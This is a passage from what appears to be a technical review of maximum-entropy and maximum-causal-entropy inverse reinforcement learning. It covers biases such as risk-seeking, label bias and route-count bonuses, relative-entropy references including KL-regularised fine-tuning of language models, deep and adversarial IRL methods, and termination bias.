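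The approximation causes only part of the problem. The exact 2008 model has two tables, one for each outcome of the shortcut. If the shortcut will succeed, both routes earn 1 and each gets half the trips. If it will fail, almost every trip takes the sure route. Averaging the two tables gives the shortcut a quarter of the trips. That would be sensible for an agent who could see which table applied before setting out, but the agent in RiskyPath cannot. The approximation then raises the share to a third because it ignores the difference between the two tables' partition functions, 5.44 for success and 2.72 for failure.

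Discounting can make the problem worse. Let R be the reward at the goal, and suppose that the sure route collects it one step later than the shortcut. The weights are then exp(γR) and about ½exp(R), so the path model prefers the shortcut when

R(1 − γ) > log 2 ≈ 0.69.

For R = 1 this requires γ below about 0.31, but for R = 10 any γ below about 0.93 is enough. At R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the model predicts that 58% of trips reach the goal by the shortcut. No policy can achieve this, because even an agent that always takes the shortcut succeeds only half the time. Gleave and Toyer describe the flaw as a "log cost": in the model, an agent can secure a lucky outcome in exchange for a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, here log 2. This penalty stays the same when all rewards double, so the bias is most severe for large reward weights, which describe consistent demonstrators.

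### Inferring actions from success

The same optimism appears in work that treats control as statistical inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to each time step a yes-or-no variable that marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this at most 1.) Planning then means assuming that every step was optimal and inferring which actions the agent probably took.

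In a deterministic environment this gives ordinary maximum-entropy RL. In a random one, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)],

where the average is over next states s′. Levine points out that one very good outcome can dominate this average even when other likely outcomes are terrible, which leads to risk-seeking behaviour. In RiskyPath, the second term for the shortcut is log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.31, although the average value of the outcomes is −49.5.

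The error arises because the inference is conditioned on the trip going well, which is evidence about the agent's luck as well as its choices. A lottery ticket can be a bad investment even though most people who became rich overnight by gambling had bought one. Given that a trip by the shortcut went well, the shortcut almost certainly succeeded, so the inferred transition probabilities differ from the real ones. Levine interprets the model as letting the agent control the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

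When differences in value are small, the logarithm of an average exponential is roughly the mean plus half the variance, so the optimism adds a bonus of about half the variance. If two equally likely next states have values of 0.1 and −0.1, the bonus is about 0.005. If the values are 1 and −1, it is 0.43, which is large enough to change behaviour noticeably. The 2008 approximation's assumption that randomness has a limited effect is therefore reasonable when the outcomes of each action differ in value by much less than 1, in units where one extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as probable.

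Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. The method then selects, from the path distributions that some policy can produce, the one closest to the optimistic distribution in relative entropy. The resulting objective is expected reward plus the entropy of the actions, with no bonus for the environment's randomness.

### Causal entropy and soft values

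*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) had already reached this objective through inverse reinforcement learning. Its method chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrated feature averages under known transition probabilities. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010), the thesis behind RiskyPath, presents the principle as a general technique for settings where information arrives over time. A later journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), extends the applications to computing equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

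As in the deterministic case, a Lagrange multiplier θⱼ on each feature average turns the constraints into a reward r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a). For fixed θ, the task is to find the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. We can solve it backwards from the last decision. There, the policy should maximise

Σ π(a|s) ( r(s, a) − log π(a|s) ),

where the sum runs over actions. If we define V(s) = log Σ exp r(s, a), this expression equals V(s) minus the relative entropy of π(·|s) from the distribution exp(r(s, a) − V(s)). Relative entropy is never negative, so the best policy is that distribution and the best attainable value is V(s).

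One step earlier, an action brings its own reward and then the value of whichever state follows. The agent has no influence over the draw, so the future is worth its average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Repeating the argument with Q in place of r gives

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) and π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the soft-value recursion. The discount factor γ also applies to the entropy, so randomness in later actions counts for less.

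The recursion handles one decision at a time, but it doesn't split probability evenly at each junction. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the branch that two of them share has a soft value of log 2, and the separate route has a value of 0. The driver therefore takes the shared branch with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3, as in the path model. Soft values are still higher for states from which the agent will have more choices, but a larger number of possible chance outcomes doesn't raise them in the same way.

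For RiskyPath, Q is 1 for the sure route and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the odds of taking the shortcut are exp(−50.5). The table compares this result with those of the other rules, all calculated without discounting.

| Rule | Probability of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 2008 path model, exact | 0.25 |
| 2008 path model, approximate | 0.33 |
| Reward plus total path entropy, with true transition probabilities | 2.3 × 10⁻²² |
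| Reward plus causal entropy | 1.2 × 10⁻²² |

The third row separates the effect of a bonus for the environment's randomness from the effect of averaging exponentiated values. The bonus adds at most log 2 to the value of a coin flip, which here doubles the odds of an action that an agent would still almost never take. The averaging causes the unlimited damage in the path models, because it lets a good outcome outweigh an arbitrarily bad one.

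These differences also affect the inferred reward. Suppose a driver takes the shortcut on 10% of trips and ends in the bad state on 5%, and the only features record where a trip ends. The causal model matches these averages when the bad state is worth 4.39 less than the goal, and it predicts the shortcut on exactly 10% of trips. The approximate path distribution matches them with a gap of only 1.85, but it puts 37% of trips on the shortcut, with most of those reaching the goal by luck. A researcher using it would conclude that the driver minds the bad outcome less than half as much as the causal model implies.

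Algorithm 1, the 2008 fitting procedure, cannot match these trips. It moves drivers forward with the true transition probabilities, but the probability it assigns to the shortcut never drops below a third, so it always predicts failure on at least a sixth of trips. Fitting would push the bad state's weight down without limit. A separate feature for taking the shortcut would let the model match the trips, but its weight would represent a dislike of the shortcut itself, which might be unrelated to the risk.

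### When the causal problem has a solution

Ziebart's 2010 derivation requires that some policy can match the feature averages and that every action has a positive probability. A small sample can violate the first requirement. If a driver takes the shortcut on ten days and fails on seven, the observed failure rate is 0.7, but no policy can exceed 0.5. Ziebart and colleagues note that computing the demonstrator's averages from the same transition model avoids this problem. Here, ten attempts would count as five expected failures. They also suggest allowing a small tolerance in the constraints, which covers demonstrators who never take some action.

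The equivalence with maximum likelihood also holds when transitions are random, but Gleave and Toyer's proof assumes that the transitions in the demonstrations follow the model exactly. A finite sample satisfies this assumption only approximately.

Expected feature counts depend on products of action probabilities from successive steps, so the constraints are not linear in the policy, and Gleave and Toyer describe the optimisation problem as non-convex in general. Ziebart's team instead optimise over the probabilities of whole action sequences, with each action conditioned only on the past. This makes the constraints linear and the problem convex, so standard gradient methods find the best weights.

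Ziebart's team tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five 100-step demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They computed the best controller for the cost function each method learned and measured its performance on the true cost. The controller from maximum-margin planning performed poorly because no cost function made the noisy demonstrations optimal. The controller from causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, which the theory guarantees for quadratic costs.

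This supports causal entropy for learning from imperfect demonstrations, but it does not show that causal entropy is better than total entropy, since the comparison was with a margin method. The simulator would also have been a weak test of risk-seeking. Its noise has the same distribution whatever the controller does, so no action is a gamble in the way the shortcut is.

### The guarantee against the worst case

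Causal entropy avoids absurd gambles, but Ziebart's team also give a more general reason to prefer it, based on a sequential version of the forecasting game that justifies maximum entropy. The forecaster sees the current state before predicting each action, and the log losses add up along the path. The opponent may choose any behaviour that produces the observed feature averages under the known transition probabilities. The maximum-causal-entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

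The soft-value recursion makes this fairly easy to prove when there is no discounting. If the forecaster announces exp(Q − V), the loss at each step is

V(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)].

The next state follows the known probabilities whatever policy the opponent chooses, so on average V(sₜ₊₁) cancels its own expectation from the step before. This leaves an expected loss of V(s₀) − θ·f̄, where f̄ is the list of observed feature averages. The loss is the same for every policy the opponent may choose. The forecast policy is one of these, so the loss must equal that policy's causal entropy. Expected log loss is smallest when the forecast matches the policy the agent follows, so any other forecast has a larger expected loss when the agent follows the forecast policy, and therefore no forecast has a smaller worst-case loss.

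The cancellation requires averaging V directly, so it fails for log E[exp V]. Ziebart's team therefore state that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states doesn't provide the guarantee. For the driver who takes the shortcut on 10% of trips, the causal forecast has an expected loss of 0.33 nats per trip, compared with 0.51 for the policy from the fitted path model.

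Ziebart's team derive the theorem from work by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid, who developed the connection between maximum entropy and robust decisions in a 2004 paper. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2013) also credits Topsøe's 1979 work, and uses the principle to estimate how an unknown environment responds to actions rather than how an agent chooses them.

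The worst-case guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities are correct and the agent knows no more about the future than the model's state contains. Suppose a driver hears on the radio whether the bridge is open and crosses only when it is. The bridge then appears to be open on every attempt, which no behaviour allowed in the game could produce. The exact 2008 model describes this driver more accurately because it lets the choice depend on what is about to happen. Adding the radio report to the state would be better still. Choosing between the entropies therefore involves an assumption about what the demonstrator knew.

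Leaving out a relevant feature doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can make it nearly useless. If proximity to schools isn't recorded, a driver who avoids schools still matches the averages of the recorded features and so remains among the behaviours that the game allows. However, the guaranteed loss equals the causal entropy of the fitted policy. If the recorded features constrain behaviour only weakly, that policy is close to uniform and the guaranteed loss is little better than that of a random guess. Errors in the averages can invalidate the guarantee, because the true behaviour may then lie outside the set that the game allows.

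The guarantee also applies only to log loss. In the earlier example with 0, 1 and 2 left turns and an average of 0.5, the fitted probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. If the score is instead the share of correct guesses, drawing each guess from these probabilities is right only 44% of the time in the worst case, while always guessing the no-turn route is right at least 50% of the time. No version of the game scores the inferred reward, or the return that a policy earns after the rewards or dynamics change.

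Finally, the causal model is neutral about risk because it evaluates a gamble by its expected reward. If a driver avoids the shortcut out of caution, the fitted weights will represent this as a stronger dislike of the bad outcome. That may be harmless for predicting the same choice again, but it can mislead if the odds change. For example, a cautious driver and one who strongly dislikes the bad outcome may respond differently to a shortcut that fails one time in a hundred.

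### Behaviour that never ends

Causal entropy also helps with tasks that have no final step. If an agent keeps choosing at random forever, every individual path has probability zero, and a sum over paths no longer defines an entropy. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each decision instead, and stays finite under discounting. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) give the problem with path entropy as a reason for using causal entropy in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others' states.

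Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, remove the discounting too. They maximise the average causal entropy per step, subject to matching the expert's long-run feature averages and keeping the population's distribution steady. Without a discount factor, soft values are defined only up to an added constant, and repeating the recursion is no longer guaranteed to bring different starting guesses closer together. They restore convergence by subtracting a fixed part of the transition probabilities, which acts much like a discount. In two numerical examples, on malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely match the expert's.

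They describe the selected policy as "the least biased explanation of the data". That is true only if causal entropy is the right measure of bias. In the earlier, discounted version, the expert follows an ordinary equilibrium and places no value on randomness, so entropy is used only to choose among the policies that fit. A good match between the predicted and actual policies therefore shows that the constraints and the selection rule together were enough for these examples, but not how far a different expert with the same averages would depart from the prediction.

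## Choosing which paths count as alternatives

Under either entropy, paths with equal reward are equally probable in a deterministic environment. The predicted share of trips along a stretch of motorway and the inferred reward therefore both depend partly on how many paths in the map include that stretch.

### Competing at each junction

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, the path model gives the separate route a third of the trips, while the action-based model from the taxi study gives it half. The action-based model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp Q*(s, a), where Q* is the reward of the best route that starts with that action. Both actions at the first junction have the same Q*, so each gets half the trips, however many routes follow it.

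Ziebart and colleagues identify this as label bias, a known problem in models that label sequences, such as the words in a sentence. Paths compete for probability only at the junction where they part. The separate route competes with the shared stretch as a whole, not with each of the two routes beyond it. A route with many junctions therefore loses probability at each one, even if the roads that branch off are no better.

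Label bias can make an inferior route the most probable one. Suppose the two routes that share a stretch each have a reward of 0.3 and the separate route has a reward of 0. The action-based model gives the separate route 43% of the trips and each of the better routes 29%. The path model gives the separate route 27% and each of the better routes 36.5%. Under the action-based model, the inferior route remains the most probable until the better routes' reward advantage exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. If the shared stretch led to ten equally good routes, the advantage would have to exceed log 10, or about 2.3.

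The two models differ only in how they value what follows a turn. The action-based model uses the reward of the best continuation, while the path model uses the soft value. Rawat and Rust find the same label bias in Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. That method treats random actions as errors, but values each action as if no errors would follow. Soft values remove label bias because each state's value accounts for all the branching after it.

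### A bonus for numerous routes

Soft values have a different bias. If N paths with the same return R start at a turn, the soft value of that turn is

log(N exp(R)) = R + ln N.

Ten paths with a return of 0 therefore account for 57.5% of trips in total, and a single path with a return of 2 accounts for 42.5%. A driver who behaved this way would average a return of 0.85 per trip, compared with 2 for always taking the single path. The single path is still more probable than any one of the ten. The bias affects predictions about groups of paths, such as all those through the town centre.

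The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of junctions, so the bonus can become large. A grid of back streets with 30 successive two-way choices, all equally good, has a bonus of 30 log 2, or about 20.8. But the bonus doesn't grow with the rewards, so it has less effect on consistent drivers, who have large reward weights. If all rewards triple, the single path has a return of 6 and gets 97.6% of the trips.

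In inference, the bias works in the opposite direction. Suppose a driver splits trips evenly between a riverside road and the town centre. The map has one path along the river and ten nearly identical ones through the centre. If the model has a feature for the riverside road, it can match the even split only when

exp(reward of river path) = 10 × exp(reward of each centre path),

so the river path must be worth ln 10, or about 2.3, more. The fitted weights describe a strong preference for the river, although the driver showed none. In a new town with one path of each kind, the model would predict the riverside road on 10 of every 11 trips. Without a feature that separates the two areas, the model would infer no such preference, but it would predict the riverside road on only 1 trip in 11 in the original town.

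### When extra options are worth having

Whether the ln N bonus is a mistake depends on why the driver's choices look random. One explanation comes from dynamic discrete choice models, which econometricians use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In these models, a person takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a part of the reward that the person can see and the observer cannot. For a driver, ε(a) might reflect a lorry blocking a lane or a passenger's request.

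If each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that often describes the largest of many random values, the observer sees exactly the choice probabilities that soft values give. Rawat and Rust therefore describe maximum causal entropy IRL as "nearly isomorphic" to these models. But in the discrete choice model, the driver always takes the best action, and the entropy term equals the average benefit of the unobserved rewards. In IRL, the driver instead values entropy directly, and Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy.

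In the economists' interpretation, the bonus is the benefit of having more options to pick from. A standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The best of N independent draws falls below x with probability

exp(−e⁻ˣ)ᴺ = exp(−N e⁻ˣ) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln N))),

which is the same distribution moved up by ln N. A driver with ten separate routes can avoid whichever ones are congested today, so the extra routes have real value. But if ten routes differ only in which side of a petrol station they pass, they share the same traffic. Their unobserved rewards are nearly equal, so the best of the ten is hardly better than any other and the bonus should be close to zero.

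Choice theorists associate this problem with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It follows from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which gives each option a positive weight and a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The path model has this form, with exp(reward) as the weight. A common example is a commuter who drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the rest. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the car and the red bus must remain equally probable. The two buses are also equally probable because they are identical, so the predicted share of car trips falls from a half to a third.

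The action-based model doesn't have this property for whole routes. Copies of a route behind the same junction split trips only among themselves, as duplicates should. But this works only if the map places similar routes behind the same junction. If ten copies branch off at the start, the action-based model also counts them separately.

Economists can also group similar options explicitly. In a nested logit model, a group of N options with equal reward R has the value R + μ ln N, where μ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the unobserved rewards within the group are more independent. Setting μ to 1 gives the path model, while setting it to 0 removes the μ ln N bonus, as the action-based model does for paths behind the same junction.

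### Weighting paths by similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction that needs no predefined groups. They study robots that learn from people, where paths are continuous motions and every path has countless near-copies. Their model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides the weight of each path by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

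p(ζ) ∝ exp(reward(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′).

The sum is over all paths ζ′ (an integral for continuous motions), and the similarity s falls along a bell curve as the distance between the two paths' features grows. Ten exact copies of a path each keep a tenth of their weight, so together they count as one path. In the earlier comparison, the ten paths with a return of 0 would get 12% of the trips instead of 57.5%, provided they all have the same features and these clearly differ from the single path's.

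The width of the bell curve determines how alike two paths must be to count as copies. If the curve is extremely wide, all paths are equally similar, and the model reduces to the ordinary path model. The same happens if the curve is extremely narrow, except that paths with identical features still count as copies. Bobu and colleagues choose the width that makes a sample of paths most probable under the resulting density estimate. As published, their formula also compares each path with itself, so a narrower curve always scores better. An implementation would presumably have to leave out this comparison or set a minimum width.

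They tested LESS on 77 people recruited online, who chose among routes around an obstacle on a grid. In a control group of 40, the two sensible routes were mirror images, and 47.5% of participants went left. The other 37 participants had two additional routes on the right, similar to the existing one. The path model predicts the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the path model's prediction but not from LESS's.

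This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it is only 19 people out of 40. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the path model from about 0.01 to about 0.08. The observed share also lies between the two predictions. In the nested logit model, it corresponds to a μ of about 0.26, or roughly a quarter of the full bonus, but this estimate is very rough with so few participants.

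To study inference, Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators that followed each model, using eight different rewards. They recovered the true reward better when they used the demonstrator's own model for inference, whichever model that was. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on real people behaving as it describes. The simulations also showed that the path model can learn too little from a demonstrated path with many near-copies, because even the correct weights give that path a low probability, and too much from a path with few near-copies.

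The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. They could not sum over all motions, so they approximated the partition function with random sets of 10 to 1,000 motions and measured how much the inferred reward varied from set to set. With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results for sets of up to 100 motions, but the difference was not significant at 300 or 1,000.

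When the researchers pooled the demonstrations from all 12 people, the ordinary path model was more consistent. They think this happened because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its inference. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. It is unclear which model is preferable with many varied demonstrations.

LESS also depends on which features enter the similarity measure. In a further simulation, it still outperformed the path model when the robot lacked two features that affected which paths the demonstrator considered similar. But Bobu and colleagues point out that if an unrecorded feature makes every option distinct to a person, that person will behave much as the path model predicts.

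### Starting from a reference policy

A more general correction is to change the weights that paths have before any reward applies. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a baseline policy and the distribution Q over the paths it produces. They look for the distribution P that has the smallest relative entropy from Q while matching the demonstrated feature averages within a tolerance. The earlier argument with Lagrange multipliers then gives

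P(ζ) = Q(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ).

If Q is uniform over paths, this is the original model for deterministic environments. In general, a group of paths with equal return R has the value R + ln Q(group), where Q(group) is the group's total reference probability. Splitting one path into ten makes no difference as long as the reference probabilities of the ten add up to that of the original path. For the driver who splits trips evenly between the river and the centre, a reference that gives each area half the probability removes the spurious preference of 2.3.

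A different reference can introduce another apparent preference. Suppose the reference comes from traffic counts in which 90% of drivers go through the centre. The same driver now appears to prefer the river by ln 9, or about 2.2. This fitted weight correctly describes how the driver differs from other people, but it doesn't measure how much the driver values either road, because it leaves out whatever attracts most people to the centre and may attract this driver too.

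A baseline policy that chooses at random isn't neutral either. If it picks uniformly at each junction, it gives the three routes in Ziebart's example reference probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as the action-based model. This reference reintroduces label bias. Even when the two routes that share a stretch are better by 0.3, the separate route is again the most probable, with 43% of the trips.

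*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the original method and relative-entropy IRL both minimise relative entropy from a reference distribution over paths. The original method's reference includes only the probabilities of the starting state and the transitions, while relative-entropy IRL also multiplies in the baseline policy's probability for each action. If all paths have the same length and every state has the same number of actions, a uniform baseline multiplies every path's weight by the same constant, so the two methods agree. Otherwise, each extra step with four possible actions lowers the log of a path's weight by ln 4, or about 1.39, under a uniform baseline compared with the original method.

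Changing the baseline policy doesn't cure the path models' optimism about luck. In RiskyPath, a baseline that chooses evenly between the sure route and the shortcut still leads to the shortcut on a third of trips, as in the approximate 2008 model. The formula reweights whole paths, including their chance outcomes. The causal model avoids this by applying the reference only to actions:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ π₀(a|s) exp Q(s, a),

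where π₀ is the reference policy and Q(s, a) is again the value of an action.

Boularias and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid needing a transition model. The transition probabilities cancel in their gradient estimate, which requires only sampled paths and the action probabilities under the baseline and sampling policies. In a 50-by-50 grid with random starting positions, they recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten sampled paths. Maximum-entropy IRL with a transition model learned from samples missed the high reward at the goal, which they attribute mainly to errors in the learned model. The experiment supports estimating the reward without a transition model, but it doesn't test how the choice of baseline affects that reward.

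The reference also limits which behavior a reward can explain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines entropy relative to an explicit reference measure on actions, which also covers continuous actions, where options can't be counted. It proves that every optimal path distribution gives zero probability to exactly the same sets of paths as the reference. If the reference is a baseline policy that never makes U-turns, no finite reward can make the model predict one, so a single recorded U-turn contradicts the model whatever its reward weights.

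In robotics, the reference can be an existing controller. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, have a person supervise a robot and take over when it behaves in a way the person dislikes. They infer only a residual reward, the difference between the person's reward and the one that the existing policy already optimises. If the old and new policies have the same entropy coefficient α, the new policy is proportional to

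π_old(a|s) exp(Q_R(s, a)/α),

where Q_R is the change in the action's soft value due to the residual reward. They report that this takes fewer interventions than the methods they compare it with.

A residual weight of zero means that the person and the old policy agree about a feature, not that the person is indifferent to it. The method also assumes that the old policy is optimal for some reward under the maximum-entropy model. Any flaws left over from the policy's training become part of the reference, and correcting them depends on the person noticing and intervening. Chen and colleagues also count the early part of each stretch without an intervention as good enough, so a person who reacts too late may appear to approve of a mistake.

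### The same formula in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, use this approach to make several models less toxic, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a prompt x and a response y, the penalised objective is

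E[r(x, y)] − β × (relative entropy of π from π_ref),

where π_ref is the original model and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Relative-entropy IRL uses the same formula for paths instead of whole responses, except that it infers the reward, which is given here.

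A uniform reference would be useless for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, each additional fragment multiplies the number of possible responses by 50,000, which adds about 10.8 to the ln N bonus. Almost all of them are nonsense, and together they would overwhelm the sensible responses unless the rewards were enormous. Using the original model as the reference avoids this because it gives nonsense very little probability. It also removes the bonus for answers that have many possible wordings, because it replaces the number of wordings with their combined probability.

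But the fine-tuned model also inherits the original model's biases. Suppose the original model gives a common misconception a probability of 10% and the correct answer 0.1%. With β = 0.1, the correct answer becomes more probable than the misconception only if its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. Patel and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy stable during training, so some of this effect is intended. A smaller β weakens the effect but also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward.

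The reference also affects attempts to infer the reward from a fine-tuned model. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Someone who looks only at the fine-tuned model's responses and assumes a uniform reference would mistake the original model's habits for rewarded behaviour. Patel and colleagues instead pair each fine-tuned response with one from the original model and look for a reward R that ranks the fine-tuned response higher. The maximum-entropy version of their standard method minimises the average of

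−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)) ),

where Δ is the difference in R between the two responses and τ is a temperature. With unlimited data and no restriction on R, the minimum occurs when R/τ equals log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so the comparison removes the influence of the reference. If fine-tuning had also reached its optimum, R would match the training reward up to scale and these constants. In practice the match is only approximate, because their R is a linear function of fixed text features and fine-tuning may stop short of the optimum. Their main method also gives extra weight to pairs that R ranks wrongly or almost equally, which can move the result further from this ratio.

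## Checking what the recovered reward tells you

The taxi model had 22 hand-picked features and a road map small enough for exact planning. A robot that learns from camera images and moves its joints continuously has neither, so later methods represent the reward with a neural network and estimate sums over paths from samples. These methods handle much larger problems, but their rewards are harder to interpret, and demonstrations from a single environment still leave many rewards possible.

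### Learning rewards when nobody can list the paths

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes a state's features and returns its reward. Fitting still uses the difference between observed and expected behaviour, now measured in visits to each state. Backpropagation uses this difference to adjust the network's weights, so raising the reward of one road also raises the reward of roads with similar features. The linear model is the special case in which the network consists of a single linear output.

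With a network, the likelihood is no longer concave in the weights, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. If the network is flexible enough to give every state its own reward, training can also lower the rewards of unvisited states without limit. Wulfmeier and colleagues add a weight-decay penalty, which favours small network weights. Part of the inductive bias thus moves from the list of features to the network's architecture and training.

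In tests, a network with two hidden layers performed about as well as the best existing methods on one benchmark and beat them on another, where the reward depended on complex interactions between features. Each update still required solving the whole planning problem.

Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel avoided that cost in 2016 with guided cost learning. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the method draws paths from a sampling distribution q and gives each path the weight

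w(ζ) = exp(reward(ζ)) / q(ζ).

The weighted average of the samples' feature counts, Σ w(ζ) f(ζ) / Σ w(ζ), estimates the model's expected feature counts without computing Z. For a neural-network reward, the gradient of the reward replaces f.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampling distribution q. For the earlier routes with 0, 1 and 2 left turns and the fitted weight of −0.834, suppose q takes the no-turn route 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. A batch of 50 samples then has a 36% chance of containing only the no-turn route. In that case the estimate is 0 left turns instead of 0.5, and fitting moves the weight away from its correct value. Guided cost learning reduces this risk by training q as it goes, with a few steps of maximum-entropy RL after each change to the reward. In practice, it also mixed in paths resembling the demonstrations and used penalties suited to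 tasks with a goal. The method uses the 2008 path model, so its theory covers only deterministic environments.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, compares single actions instead of whole paths. Its design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them apart from real data. Here the policy π produces actions, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator:

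D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ).

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is the policy's entropy, so training the policy is maximum-entropy RL with f as the reward. At the optimum, the policy matches the demonstrator's and the discriminator's best output is D = ½. This implies f(s, a) = log π(a|s), so the learned function is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

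Gleave and Toyer point out that the AIRL discriminator's objective agrees with maximum-entropy IRL only when there is no discounting, yet researchers routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems. They also note that training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

Some methods leave out the partition function altogether. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, study agents that infer a demonstrator's goal from a single path. As in the taxi model's prediction of destinations, Bayes' rule makes the probability of goal g proportional to

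P(g) exp(reward of the path under g) / Z(g),

where Z(g) is larger for goals that many paths serve well. Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand. The path earns 3 under an easy goal with Z = 100 and 2 under a hard goal with Z = 10. Ignoring Z makes the easy goal 2.7 times as probable, but the full formula gives the hard goal a probability of 79%. Wantlin and colleagues prove that one earlier method, which matches the states a demonstrator visits without accounting for Z, systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy.

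More recent work tries to stabilize training. Adversarial methods are sensitive to their settings because they train the reward and the policy against each other. Non-adversarial methods alternate one round of policy improvement with one small change to the reward, but a badly chosen step can still make the fit worse. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) limits each change to the reward. It replaces the log likelihood with an approximation that holds the policy fixed and has the same value and slope at the current reward, then bounds the approximation's error by how far the reward moves. Within the resulting region, every step raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. This guarantee requires computing the best policy for each reward exactly.

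Their practical algorithm, PIRO, approximates this scheme by adding adaptive step sizes and a few extra gradient steps to Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used maximum-entropy RL algorithm. They report that it trains more stably than earlier methods and needs few samples. It matches or beats leading methods at imitation and reward recovery on simulated robots, and they also applied it successfully to recorded animal behaviour.

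The guarantee applies to the likelihood, which depends on the reward only through the policy. Two rewards that produce the same policy fit the demonstrations equally well, so a steadily rising likelihood cannot be used to tell which one is the true reward.

### Termination bias

Many simulated tasks end early, for example when a robot falls over. Mathematically, the agent then enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the reward in that state still affects its decisions. Gleave and Toyer warn that implementations often leave this reward out, which in effect sets it to zero. The agent then does best to prolong the episode if the reward at every step is positive, or to end it if the reward is negative.

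One example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. A reward of 1 at every step until termination contains no information about hopping. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, falling after 20 steps earns a discounted total of 18.2, while staying up for 1,000 steps earns almost 100. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a constant positive reward like this is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. With a reward of −1, the totals are −18.2 and almost −100, so the best policy is to fall over immediately.

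The form of the reward can determine its sign before any learning. In adversarial training, −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative. A method that uses only the positive reward has an advantage on Hopper, and one that uses only the negative reward has an advantage on tasks where the agent should reach a goal quickly. AIRL adds the two, so its reward can have either sign. But AIRL removes the absorbing state from its training data, so it cannot learn a reward for that state.

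The entropy bonus also counts as a reward for continuing. An agent with four actions can earn up to log 4, or 1.39, per step by choosing at random. If it earns no entropy after termination, it may prefer to continue even when every step has a reward of −1.

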